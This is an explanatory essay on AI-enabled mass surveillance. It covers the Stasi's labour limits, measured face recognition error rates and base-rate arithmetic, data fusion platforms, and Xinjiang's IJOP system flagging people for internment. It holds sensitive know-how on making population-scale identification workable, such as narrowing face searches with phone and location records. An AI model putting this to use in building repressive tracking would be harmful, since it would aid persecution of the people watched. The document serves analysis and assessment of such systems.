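# AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance and the Risk of Catastrophic Control

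## What mass surveillance is and what AI changes

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of information about a whole population or crowd, without prior suspicion of the individuals in it. Governments practised it long before computers, by opening mail, tapping telephone lines and paying informers. In recent years they have added artificial intelligence (AI). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) defines AI as machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, a definition it takes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In surveillance, most of the predictions are simple, such as that two photographs probably show the same person or that a stretch of sound probably contains certain words.

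People object to mass surveillance systems on two grounds. Human rights advocates point to lost privacy, silenced speech and mistaken police stops. A smaller group of researchers worries that a government could know so much about its subjects that they could never remove it. A camera network can violate people's rights without making a permanent dictatorship more likely, so anyone assessing one needs clear definitions first.

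### The basic terms

In targeted surveillance, the police or an intelligence service pick out a person, usually for a stated reason, and then follow, bug or search that person. Mass surveillance covers everyone in a street, or everyone whose data passes through a cable or is held in a database, and identifies suspects, if there are any, afterwards. A police camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist (a set of stored faces) counts as mass surveillance even though the police want only the people on the list, because the software has to measure every face in the street to find them.

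Face recognition is used for both verification and identification, which are easy to confuse. In verification, the software compares one face with one record to check whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks a phone or goes through a passport gate. In identification, it compares one face with many records to find out who someone is, and that person may not have claimed an identity or even noticed the camera. Identifying people by a bodily trait, such as a face, iris or voice, is called biometric identification. Each extra record adds another chance of a wrong match, so a low error rate in verification does not imply a low error rate in identification.

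Sania and colleagues, following political science, define authoritarian rule as limited pluralism, limited political competition or an executive that answers to nobody. They also call some practices authoritarian, such as intimidating opponents before any protest has begun, and elected governments can adopt these practices too. Their six cases include police systems in China and Russia, face recognition vans in Britain and a number-plate network in the United States.

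A totalitarian regime goes beyond monopolising political power and claims control over all of public and private life. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, distinguishes it by the complete and enforced subservience of everyone to the state. Heavy surveillance alone does not show that a regime is totalitarian. East Germany had one of the densest secret police forces in history, but Spiekermann (2014) recounts in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* that historians still disagree about whether it was totalitarian in its last two decades. Some describe a "subtle totalitarianism", while others think the existence of an opposition counts against the label.

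### The old limit was labour

Before computers, every act of surveillance took somebody's time. Someone had to stand on the corner, listen through headphones or steam open the letter, and then someone else had to read the report. The East German Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows this limit most clearly because it tried harder than almost anyone to overcome it and because its files survive.

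When the East German regime collapsed, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 173,000 informants, according to the historian Gary Bruce in Spiekermann's collection. That was about one in 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80. The BStU, the German authority that kept the Stasi's records, gives the same staff figure but 189,000 informants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), which reports the higher count, puts the population at 16 million. These figures imply one employee or informant for every 57 to 61 residents, including children.

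That ratio depends heavily on who counts as a watcher. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian at the BStU, estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 of the full-time staff did any surveillance, and that the rest included clerks and guards. He also considered the usual informant totals far too high, and cited an internal Stasi report that listed 109,281 informants in 1988. Bruce uses the larger total of 173,000, but points out that some 30,000 of them only lent the Stasi their homes for meetings, and that another 33,300 reported only in general terms on the public mood.

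| Who counts as a watcher | Watchers | Residents per watcher |
|---|---|---|
| All staff and 189,000 informants (BStU) | 280,015 | 57 |
| All staff and 173,000 informants (Bruce, in Spiekermann) | 264,015 | 61 |
| All staff and the 109,281 informants on the Stasi's own list | 200,296 | 80 |
| 45,000 surveillance staff, and informants without the home-lenders and mood reporters | 154,700 | 103 |
| All staff, no informants | 91,015 | 176 |

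The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had about 7,000 employees before the war, less than a tenth of the Stasi's staff, for a population more than three times as large. However, it could rely on ordinary people to volunteer denunciations.

The national ratio also overstates the Stasi's capacity, because an informant's report was of no use until an officer dealt with it. Bruce studied the district of Perleberg, which had about 90,000 inhabitants and more than 600 informants. He gives the number of officers who carried out surveillance as 24 in one passage and 18 in another, or one for every 3,750 to 5,000 residents. In 1987 these officers held 2,787 meetings with informants, who wrote more than 5,000 reports that year, or more than 200 per officer. Promotion depended partly on the number of meetings, and quality suffered as a result.

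Jens Gieseke, another contributor to Spiekermann's volume, finds it misleading to say that the Stasi totally penetrated East German society, which the BStU describes as under "total surveillance". The district figures support his view, as does a case from the village of Dabel. Somebody painted hostile graffiti there in the 1960s, once on the local policeman's house. The Stasi failed for years to find out who it was, although a historian later identified 46 informants among the villagers.

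Telephone tapping had the same limit. Schmole, in *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* (2006), a history of the Stasi's wiretapping department, describes staff in the 1960s who listened through headphones and took down conversations by hand. When they had a tape, they played it several times to separate political information from chat about relatives. On one day in October 1978, a single unit covered 14 lines between East and West Berlin and recorded 783 calls. From these it produced 189 transcripts and identified 33 items of operational significance, about one for every 24 calls, including one planned escape to the West. If the calls lasted five minutes on average (an assumption, since the record gives no lengths), listening to each of them once would have taken about 65 hours, or eight working shifts.

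### Which tasks software takes over

If a security service tapped those 14 lines today, software could do much of the work in each of the early steps.

- **Recognising.** The Stasi needed a subscriber list, or a listener who knew the voice. Software compares a voice, a face or a number plate with stored records and returns the likeliest match.
- **Transcribing.** From the mid-1960s the Stasi had recorders that started by themselves when someone lifted the receiver, but a person still had to type out the tape, partly because tape was scarce and the department wanted to use it again. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text with nobody listening.
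- **Translating.** The wiretappers kept foreign-language sections, staffed mostly by women, for the calls of diplomats and journalists. Machine translation gives an officer a readable version of a language that nobody in the building speaks.
- **Summarising.** Evaluators condensed conversations into reports, some of which went up to the minister. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, can condense a transcript or a month of them.
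- **Flagging.** This was the rewinding of the tape, the search for 33 items in 783 calls. The Stasi saw the attraction early and in 1969 began testing data-processing programs with which it hoped to sift telephone traffic. Software can now mark the calls that match a description, including a description in ordinary words such as "plans to leave the country".

Sania and colleagues write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. They take this from earlier work and do not measure it, so the reduction is much more certain than any particular figure for its size. Some of the saving is lost because software mishears and mistranslates, and can leave the one sentence that mattered out of a summary. A careful service has to pay people to check what the software flags, so it saves less than a careless one.

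Cheap processing also lets a surveillance service collect calls before it chooses its suspects. A service with eight listeners has to choose which lines to monitor before it hears anything, so it needs some idea of whom it suspects. One that can transcribe and search every line does not have to choose in advance, and it can go back to last year's calls when someone becomes of interest. Labour costs used to push governments towards targeted surveillance whether or not the law did, and AI weakens that pressure.

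Software does not necessarily replace informants, who sat in living rooms and staff canteens, where conversation left no record for a program to process. But informants were also unreliable in ways that software is not. In guidelines from 1953, the Stasi complained of informants who "spoke out of both sides of their mouth" because officers had pressed them too hard. Bruce describes a teacher who asked to stop informing on grounds of conscience, but dropped the request when his officer asked whether he liked his job. Where software can do the watching, a government has fewer people to recruit, threaten or keep loyal.

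In the later steps, somebody has to decide what a flagged conversation means and whether to act on it, however good the recording is. Stasi reports are full of workers grumbling about wages and prices. The Stasi filed most of these complaints as "politically unclear" rather than "hostile" and left the grumblers alone. Officials can avoid the work of deciding by approving whatever the software recommends without reading it, but only if the government chooses to tolerate the mistakes.

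Arrest and punishment still take officers, courts and cells. From the 1970s the Stasi favoured *Zersetzung*, a covert campaign to wreck a person's reputation and nerves. It directly affected only between 1,000 and 10,000 people, and some historians say the agency lacked the resources to target more. AI might help to plan such a campaign. Physical coercion, for now, needs people willing to carry it out, and a government that can watch everyone may still be able to punish only a few of them at once.

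### Why a tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing and making something of their lives. A government that permanently ruled the world and kept everyone in subjection could also qualify, because it could destroy nearly as much of humanity's potential even while billions of people went on living.

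80,000 Hours argues that a totalitarian regime that lasted for millennia would end any hope of improvement, and calls this a fate as bad as extinction or worse. Many people would dispute the comparison, since a life under tyranny may still be worth living. But a tyranny meets the definition if it is permanent and forecloses most of the future, whether or not it is worse than extinction.

Both conditions are demanding. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population, yet by this definition they did not cause an existential catastrophe, because Cambodia outlived them. The term classifies events by what can never be recovered, not by how much the victims suffered. Scope also matters. A dictatorship that one country's people could never end would be catastrophic control, but the rest of humanity would still have its future unless the dictatorship came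 to determine that too.

The general term for such permanence is lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as a form of rule, becomes so stable that it lasts for a very long time. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most totalitarian regimes so far have survived for only a few decades. Any claim that a future one would be permanent is therefore a forecast, and it needs an argument about what has changed.

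### The questions for an assessor

Someone judging a particular surveillance system should first establish what it can do in the conditions where the police or the security service use it, such as whether it can pick a face out of a crowd, and then how it affects people. Some people end up in a police station because of it. Others may stay away from a lawful demonstration because they think they are being watched, and this chilling effect does not appear in arrest figures.

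It is worth asking only then which harms the system can lead to, from a wrongful arrest to the destruction of an organised opposition, and after that whether any of those harms could be permanent. Most systems will be ruled out before the question of permanence arises, and an assessor who starts with it will tend to treat every camera as if it could end freedom. The remaining question is what restrains the system, which may be a statute, a court, a company that declines to sell or an official who declines to obey. The assessor has to ask whether each restraint would still work if the government turned against it.

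## Measuring what a face recognition network can do

A face recognition network consists of cameras, software and stored photographs, and a weakness in any of them limits what the police can do with it. Vendors and police forces often quote an accuracy of 99% or more. These figures usually come from good photographs and one software setting, so they may not hold on the street.

### From the camera to the officer

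Patrick Grother tests face recognition software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He explains in *Face Recognition* (2026) that the software first finds the faces in an image and lines them up in a standard position. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of photographs, then turns each face into a list of numbers called a template or embedding. Two photographs of the same person should give similar lists, even if the lighting or expression differs.

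The police have already run the watchlist photographs through the same network. The software scores how similar the passer-by's numbers are to those from each photograph. If the highest score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

Some developers score similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and others on one from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against treating any of these scores as the probability that two pictures show the same person. The operator's choice of threshold is a policy decision, because raising it lets more people on the watchlist pass unnoticed, while lowering it flags more people who are not on the list. Better software or better pictures can reduce both errors at once.

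Detectives searching for a suspect after a crime often use no threshold. The software gives them a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, to review. Such a search always produces candidates, even when the culprit is not in the database, so the reviewer has to judge whether any of them is the culprit.

People are poor at judging whether two photographs show the same person. Policing Insight, a trade publication, reports error rates of up to 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests of this skill. Grother also rates software far above people for unfamiliar faces, although people may do better with twins, siblings and faces they know well. An officer who checks an alert is therefore a weaker safeguard than police descriptions suggest, unless the officer also uses other information, such as the person's identity papers or the facts of the case.

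### What the best software achieves

Developers submit their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs they have not seen. NIST's one-to-many ranking compares how many people each product misses at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, as Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains. At this rate, 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database still return a match. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading products each miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find.

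In an earlier round, the French company Idemia scored 99.88% on a set of 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had again achieved top performance in the newest round. This is the vendor's own account, but it fits a long run of improvement across the industry.

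Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and had ten products search for it using other photographs of him. The products could rank the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in shadow or in full profile. They still failed on a few photographs, including one for which the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates.

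He concludes that a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is good enough. Even then, he makes exceptions for cases such as twins.

Police searches often fail to meet these conditions. Faces change quickly in adolescence, and one 2024 product missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when comparing them with photographs taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The software can also be out of date. In late 2025, British police were still searching their national database with a version from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

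NIST's ranking also uses a threshold that would be far too lenient for a busy street. It allows a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, so a camera that scans 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist would produce 300 false alerts. Police can choose a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

### Test photographs and street footage

For a mugshot or a visa photograph, a person stands still and faces the lens. A street camera may catch the same person from above, moving and wearing a hat, with the sun behind them. Grother calls the range of conditions in which recognition works the "capture envelope". These conditions include head angle, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and anything that hides part of the face.

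Outside the envelope, the software misses more people and can also produce more false matches. Grother shows that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against the wrong person, and that false matches become more frequent as the head turns away from the camera. A police force that installs cheap cameras may therefore find fewer of the people it is looking for and stop more people by mistake.

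*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of the software behind the Police National Database, which detectives search after a crime. With no minimum match score, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches among about 180,000 reference images. The test pictures were custody-style photographs, phone photographs and selfies, all in focus and with about 200 pixels between the eyes. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police in real investigations typically submit images from security cameras, phones, dashboards, doorbells and social media. The near-perfect result does not apply to the worst of those images.

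The National Physical Laboratory's newest street test, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), is closer to live surveillance. It used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Researchers had mixed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, into crowds of about 132,000 people and asked each volunteer to walk past the cameras ten times, which gave nearly 4,000 chances to recognise a volunteer. The laboratory compared faces in the video with 180,000 stored images, then projected the false alert rates for watchlists of a more typical size.

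| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts, 180,000 images | Projected rate, 18,000 images | Projected rate, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

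Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. Raising the threshold from 45 to 55 cut false alerts by 85% and lost fewer than 5% of the people the software should have found, which looks like a good trade-off for most purposes.

The false alert rates are much less certain than they look in the table. At threshold 55 they are based on seven alerts set off by three volunteers. The true rate could easily be nearly twice as high, or much lower.

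The conditions were also favourable. All five days were bright and sunny, and the researchers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even so, the share of volunteers the software found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. It might find a smaller share in rain or after dark.

### Differences by sex and ethnicity

In 2019 NIST published the first study of how errors in one-to-many searches vary between demographic groups, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The study covered 189 products from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. In one-to-one comparisons, many products gave false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches, African American women had higher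 false positive rates. Joy Buolamwini, whose earlier research helped prompt the study, called it a comprehensive rebuttal of claims that the industry had overcome bias.

Those products are now obsolete, but the problem remains. NIST has since measured false positives for men and women born in four regions. With one product, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women. A buyer can therefore avoid most of the disparity by choosing the right product.

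Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database NIST searched, which held about 94,000 East Asian women and only 28,000 eastern European women. An East Asian woman therefore had more similar people to be confused with. If false matches occurred only within a group, and were equally likely in each, this imbalance would account for a factor of about 3.4. The remaining factor of roughly 60 would have to come from the software. Because the results depend on who is in the database, NIST warns that its figures do not carry over to other databases.

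A single threshold turns such differences into unequal treatment, because the system normally cannot adjust to the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory tested the face recognition software used with the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.8, it measured false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found only 91.9% of the people it should have found.

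A stricter setting would thus have removed the measured disparity in false positives, but it would also have missed more suspects. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes how some police forces pressed for the setting that gave them more leads. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, replied to the laboratory's findings that trained staff check every match and that it had bought a new product, which the police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. These checks matter because the police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, and a careless check can end in a wrongful arrest.

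The newer street test looks better. At threshold 55, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups in either kind of error. The software found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a gap that could be chance. But there were only seven false alerts, too few to show even a large difference between groups. The three people who set them off were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man.

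Threshold 50 produced enough false alerts to show a pattern. Black women had a false alert rate of 2.67% against the full 180,000 images, while white volunteers had no false alerts. With a watchlist of 18,000, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the College of Policing suggests for most operations. With 1,800 images it would be about 1 in 3,700, which the laboratory accepts as fair, so the same product can pass or fail depending on the size of the watchlist.

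### How many alerts are right

The chance that an alert sent to an officer is correct depends on the error rates and on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 20 are on the watchlist. The software finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It produces 18 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 64% of the alerts are right. In general, if *p* is the share of the crowd on the watchlist, *t* the share of those people whom the software finds and *F* the false positive identification rate, then

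share of alerts that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| On the watchlist, per 100,000 | False positive identification rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 57,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

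The software is equally accurate in the second and last rows. Most of its alerts in the last row are wrong only because hardly anyone on the list passed the camera. A police force searching for a few rare suspects should expect this, and it cannot infer from a low error rate per face that most of the people it stops will be on its list.

Wanted people can be rare in practice. Brumfiel reported in *Civil rights advocates say laws need to catch up with AI technology* that police in London scanned more than 80,000 faces in the spring of 2023 and made two arrests. Arrests are not the same as correct alerts, since police may recognise someone they have no reason to arrest, but the figures give an idea of how many faces police scan for each result.

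The scale has grown a great deal since then. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, used police records to count about 7 million scans in England and Wales in roughly the first eleven months of 2025. London's Metropolitan Police made 3.51 million of them, South Wales Police 1.84 million and Essex Police 1.18 million, although the Essex figure stops in August. These figures count faces scanned, so a commuter who passes the same van every week would be counted many times, though the group describes the total as 7 million people.

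Seven million scans would have produced about 1,230 false alerts with watchlists of 18,000 images, or about 120 with watchlists of 1,800, if every force had achieved the rates that the National Physical Laboratory projects at threshold 55. This estimate is rough because forces have also used other software, but it suggests that Britain is more likely to have hundreds or low thousands of false alerts a year than tens of thousands, provided that the police keep the threshold high and the watchlists short.

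### From a watchlist to a whole population

A government might want to recognise everybody instead of a few thousand suspects. If it issues identity cards with photographs, it already has the stored faces.

A longer list brings more false matches, and a short formula gives the increase. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that one comparison between two different people passes the threshold, and *N* the number of people on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false match is (1 − *f*)^*N*. The false positive identification rate is therefore

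*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is close to *N* × *f* as long as the result is small. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula.

In the example above, *F* was 1 in 10,000. If the watchlist had 10,000 people on it, *f* must have been about 1 in 100 million. With the same software and a list of 7 million people, slightly less than the population of Hong Kong, *F* rises from 0.01% to about 7%. Out of 100,000 passers-by, about 6,800 would match someone else's record.

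The operator could compensate by raising the threshold, but the false match rate would have to fall 700-fold, which takes between nine and ten halvings. In the Corsight test, the rate halved with each increase of about 3.5 points in the threshold. At that pace, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 55 to about 88, far above the highest setting the laboratory measured. The software was already missing 17% of the volunteers at 63.

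Returning a wrong person in 7% of scans would make a system unworkable if it sent an officer after every match, but would do much less harm if the system only logged where people go. When the list covers the whole population, everyone has a correct record on it, and the software finds that record 90% of the time in this example. If the two kinds of error are independent, 84% of scans would return only the right person, and another 6% would return the right person and at least one wrong one. About 9% would return nothing, and fewer than 1% would return only wrong people. A government could tolerate these errors, especially since most people pass many cameras in a day and the right record will usually have the highest score.

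Real systems can produce fewer or more false positives than the formula predicts. NIST notes that most products make *N* separate comparisons, as the formula assumes, but that a significant minority keep the false positive rate steady however long the list grows. False positives can exceed the prediction when the list covers a whole population, because it then includes everyone's relatives. A population register will include a passer-by's twin, which a watchlist of suspects seldom will, and identical twins get scores as high as a genuine match. Twins and other multiple births made up 3.2% of births in the United States in 2022, according to figures that Grother cites.

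Hong Kong is building a camera network that might make such tracking possible. On 16 November 2026 its police added face recognition to SmartView, a camera programme they started in 2024. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* reports that the network has about 5,000 cameras and is planned to reach 60,000 by 2028, which would be about one for every 120 residents. The police credit the cameras with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests. Those results came before the rollout, so they are evidence of the value of ordinary cameras and whatever other tools the police were using, but provide little evidence about face recognition.

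Security chief Chris Tang has said that the AI functions will be used on people, "such as tracking a criminal suspect". Police commissioner Joe Chow has promised that nobody will abuse the system. To tell whether SmartView is a tool for finding suspects or for following everyone, an outsider needs to know whose faces are on the list and how long the police keep the record of each match, neither of which can be inferred from the number of cameras.

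Face recognition also fails when people turn away or cover their faces. Software can then compare their build, their clothes or the way they walk (their gait). This works from behind and at distances where a face is only a few pixels wide, but people change their clothes, and a heavy bag or a sore knee changes how they walk. Few governments have a register of gaits like the ones they have of faces, so the method is better suited to following an unnamed person from one camera to the next than to identifying them. The NIST tests that Grother lists cover faces, irises, fingerprints, tattoos and voices, but not gait, so buyers lack a comparable public measure of how well gait recognition works.

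Location and time help more. If a camera at a railway station picks up a face at 8.05, the person cannot be someone another camera recognised across the city at 8.03. If phone records place 3,000 people near the station at that moment, the software can compare the face with 3,000 records instead of 7 million. At the same false match rate per comparison, the chance of a false match drops from 7% to about 0.003%. Number plates and ticket purchases can narrow the search in the same way.

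Darren Byler, an anthropologist who has worked in the Chinese region of Xinjiang for over a decade, told Brumfiel that the authorities there can enter the name of any of 25 million registered residents and see where that person is and where they were on previous days. Outsiders do not know exactly how the system works, so Byler relies on interviews and on articles in Chinese police journals. He says AI analyses phones and number plates as well as faces.

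Narrowing the search can also introduce mistakes. Someone who leaves their phone at home drops off the list of 3,000, and the software may then match their face to somebody who is on it. The software is most likely to confuse siblings, and location is least useful for telling them apart when they live together, because they often travel together.

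## Assessing systems that combine records and read text

Phone and ticket records help software recognise a face, and recognising the face makes those records more useful to the police. A face match by itself shows an officer that a particular person was on a street corner at 8.05. An officer who can also see that person's calls, train tickets, purchases and relatives may be able to work out why they were there, whom they met and where to wait for them the next day.

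Data fusion joins records from separate sources into one file per person. Early in 2026 Marc Hofer, a security researcher in Amsterdam, found an unprotected Chinese data fusion platform on the internet. Zheng reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that its designers intended it for the police of Zhangjiakou, which hosted part of the 2022 Winter Olympics. The platform held about 12,000 files, more than 300 of them on foreign journalists, according to Al Jazeera's *هكذا تراقب الصين الأجانب.. تتبع واسع ولصيق للمقيمين والزوار*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Some of the journalists had never been to the city.

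The platform combined camera sightings with medical records, bills, and train and air journeys, including seat numbers. It also recorded fuel purchases, favourite shops and visits to places where citizens hand in petitions. RTVI's *СМИ узнали подробности работы китайской системы слежки за иностранцами* reports that it linked three Pakistani men to one another because a street camera had filmed them together.

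Zheng describes the platform as a demonstration version loaded with real data, and Al Jazeera cautions that its existence does not prove that officers used it in operations. The platform is therefore good evidence of which records the police can combine, but weak evidence of what they do with them.

### How separate records become an instruction

A fusion system must first work out which records belong to the same person. In China this is often easy, because many public and private services require the national identity card, and its number appears in each set of records. When records do not share a number, software compares names, dates of birth and addresses, and gives more weight to agreement that is less likely to happen by chance. If a detail agrees in a fraction *m* of record pairs that belong to the same person, and in a fraction *u* of pairs that belong to different people, then agreement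 multiplies the odds of a true match by *m*/*u*.

Suppose one person in 25,000 has a given date of birth and one in 14 has a given surname. In a region of 25 million people, about 70 residents would share both, so the software needs an address or a phone number to tell them apart.

The system then puts the matched records in one file and applies rules to it, such as "has been abroad for more than six months", or calculates a score from many details. If a rule applies or the score is high enough, it sends an instruction to a police officer, a border post or a machine at a door. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how this happened to Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who was in China in 2019. She put her identity card on a scanner at the entrance to a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and the guards pulled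 her aside. The camera only had to confirm that she was the person on the card, and the alarm depended on what the authorities had stored about her.

Small errors in matching add up as the file grows. If each of 20 records has a 99% chance of belonging to the right person, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 belong to that person is about 82%.

### What the Xinjiang platform collected

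The best-documented fusion system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where about 13 million of the roughly 25 million residents are Uyghurs or other Turkic Muslims. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the app that police and other officials used to exchange information with the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer its screens and source code.

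The platform drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and the entry systems of schools and housing estates. It also used Wi-Fi sniffers, which pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards before filling up at petrol stations. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly read the codes of people's phones as they walked through.

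Officials typed the rest into the app, which had fields for a person's height, blood type, religious status, bank account, relatives and car, including its colour. In a separate programme, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65 and entered them in searchable databases, which the police could link through the identity number.

This took an enormous amount of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit households regularly. If all of them had served at once, there would have been one for every 125 residents, not counting police. At its end, the Stasi had one employee or informant for about every 60 East Germans. The authorities in Xinjiang still needed a large staff, but automation let them direct it centrally. The app logged where officials were when they submitted information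 and scored how well they completed their tasks.

### Which behaviour it flagged

Human Rights Watch found that the app sent officers "investigative missions". An officer received an alert about a person, car or event, went to find out more, and filled in a form whose last question was whether the police should investigate further.

| What set off the alert | Explanations the officer could choose from, or questions to ask |
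|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no domestic use, no explanation |
| A vehicle the system had lost track of | Left Xinjiang, unused, under repair, lent to someone, sold |
| An identity card the system had lost track of | Working elsewhere, at school, in hospital, abroad, in criminal detention, in political education |
| Staying abroad "too long" | Which country, why, which contacts there, what is on the phone |
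| Moving into or out of a district | When, why, with whom, to what address |

Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, Viber and virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online. Other conduct treated as suspicious included avoiding the front door, donating to a mosque, and preaching the Quran without permission. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention.

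People could come under suspicion because of their relatives. An officer could receive a mission to investigate someone whose relative had a new phone number, had left the country three days earlier or could not be reached, even if the person being investigated had done nothing unusual.

Most of the platform's logic seemed to consist of simple conditions. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, an officer had to investigate the driver. A long list of such weak signs can flag far more people than the police might have good reason to look for, even if each sign flags only a few. If 50 unrelated conditions each flagged one resident in 200, together they would flag about 22% of the population, or 5.5 million people in a region of 25 million. These rates are hypothetical, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real ones.

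### From a flag to a camp

The China Cables, classified documents from 2017 that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, include a bulletin on the daily use of the platform. According to the bulletin, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in seven days in June 2017. Officials placed 15,683 people in internment camps and formally arrested another 706.

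About 64% of the people flagged went to a camp, 3% went into the criminal justice system and some 8,000 avoided both. The bulletin explains that officials could not find some of the 8,000, and that others had died and somebody else was using their identity cards. Officials also found students and government employees "difficult to handle".

Detaining a million people at 15,683 a week would take 64 weeks. Estimates from the time put the number in the camps at up to one million. The bulletin makes that estimate plausible, but one week of data is not enough to confirm it.

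Other bulletins show how widely the authorities searched. One instructed local officials to screen almost 2 million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, for links to terrorist groups. Another covered 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Data from the platform showed that 75 of them were in China, and the bulletin listed these by citizenship, including 26 Turks and one Kyrgyz.

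TRT World's *HRW* reports on a later leak, in which Human Rights Watch obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged them between mid-2016 and late 2018, most of them for lawful behaviour. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about 10% of cases. One woman, "Mrs T", was detained for "links with sensitive countries" because she had received calls from her sister's foreign number. Others were detained for repeatedly switching off their phones or for having "unstable thoughts".

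The Chinese government disputes nearly all of this. Its embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication" and said that there were no detention camps in Xinjiang, only vocational centres that prevented terrorism. It also said that trainees could go home regularly and that there had been no terrorist incident for three years. The violence it referred to was real. Riots in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013 onwards.

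The embassy's description of the camps is hard to reconcile with the leaked manual, which requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating Chinese classified documents, judged the papers genuine. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that the platform could find terrorists, because a government that detains hundreds of thousands of people may well detain some who would have turned violent, however it chose them.

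### Where the documents stop

Human Rights Watch had the app itself but never logged in or connected to the servers, so it saw the forms that officers used but not the data in them. It calls the central system largely a black box. It inferred that the platform monitored everybody in Xinjiang, and this inference is well supported, since local governments told officials to collect data from "everyone in every household".

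The role of AI is much less certain. Mulvenon described the platform as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes machine learning for human judgement. Human Rights Watch found mostly if-then rules in the app and could not tell whether the central system used anything more sophisticated. Sania and colleagues conclude that sophisticated software processed the camera images, while simple rules determined who was detained. Their conclusion fits the evidence from the app better than Mulvenon's description does, and it implies that a government can detain people on this scale without advanced AI.

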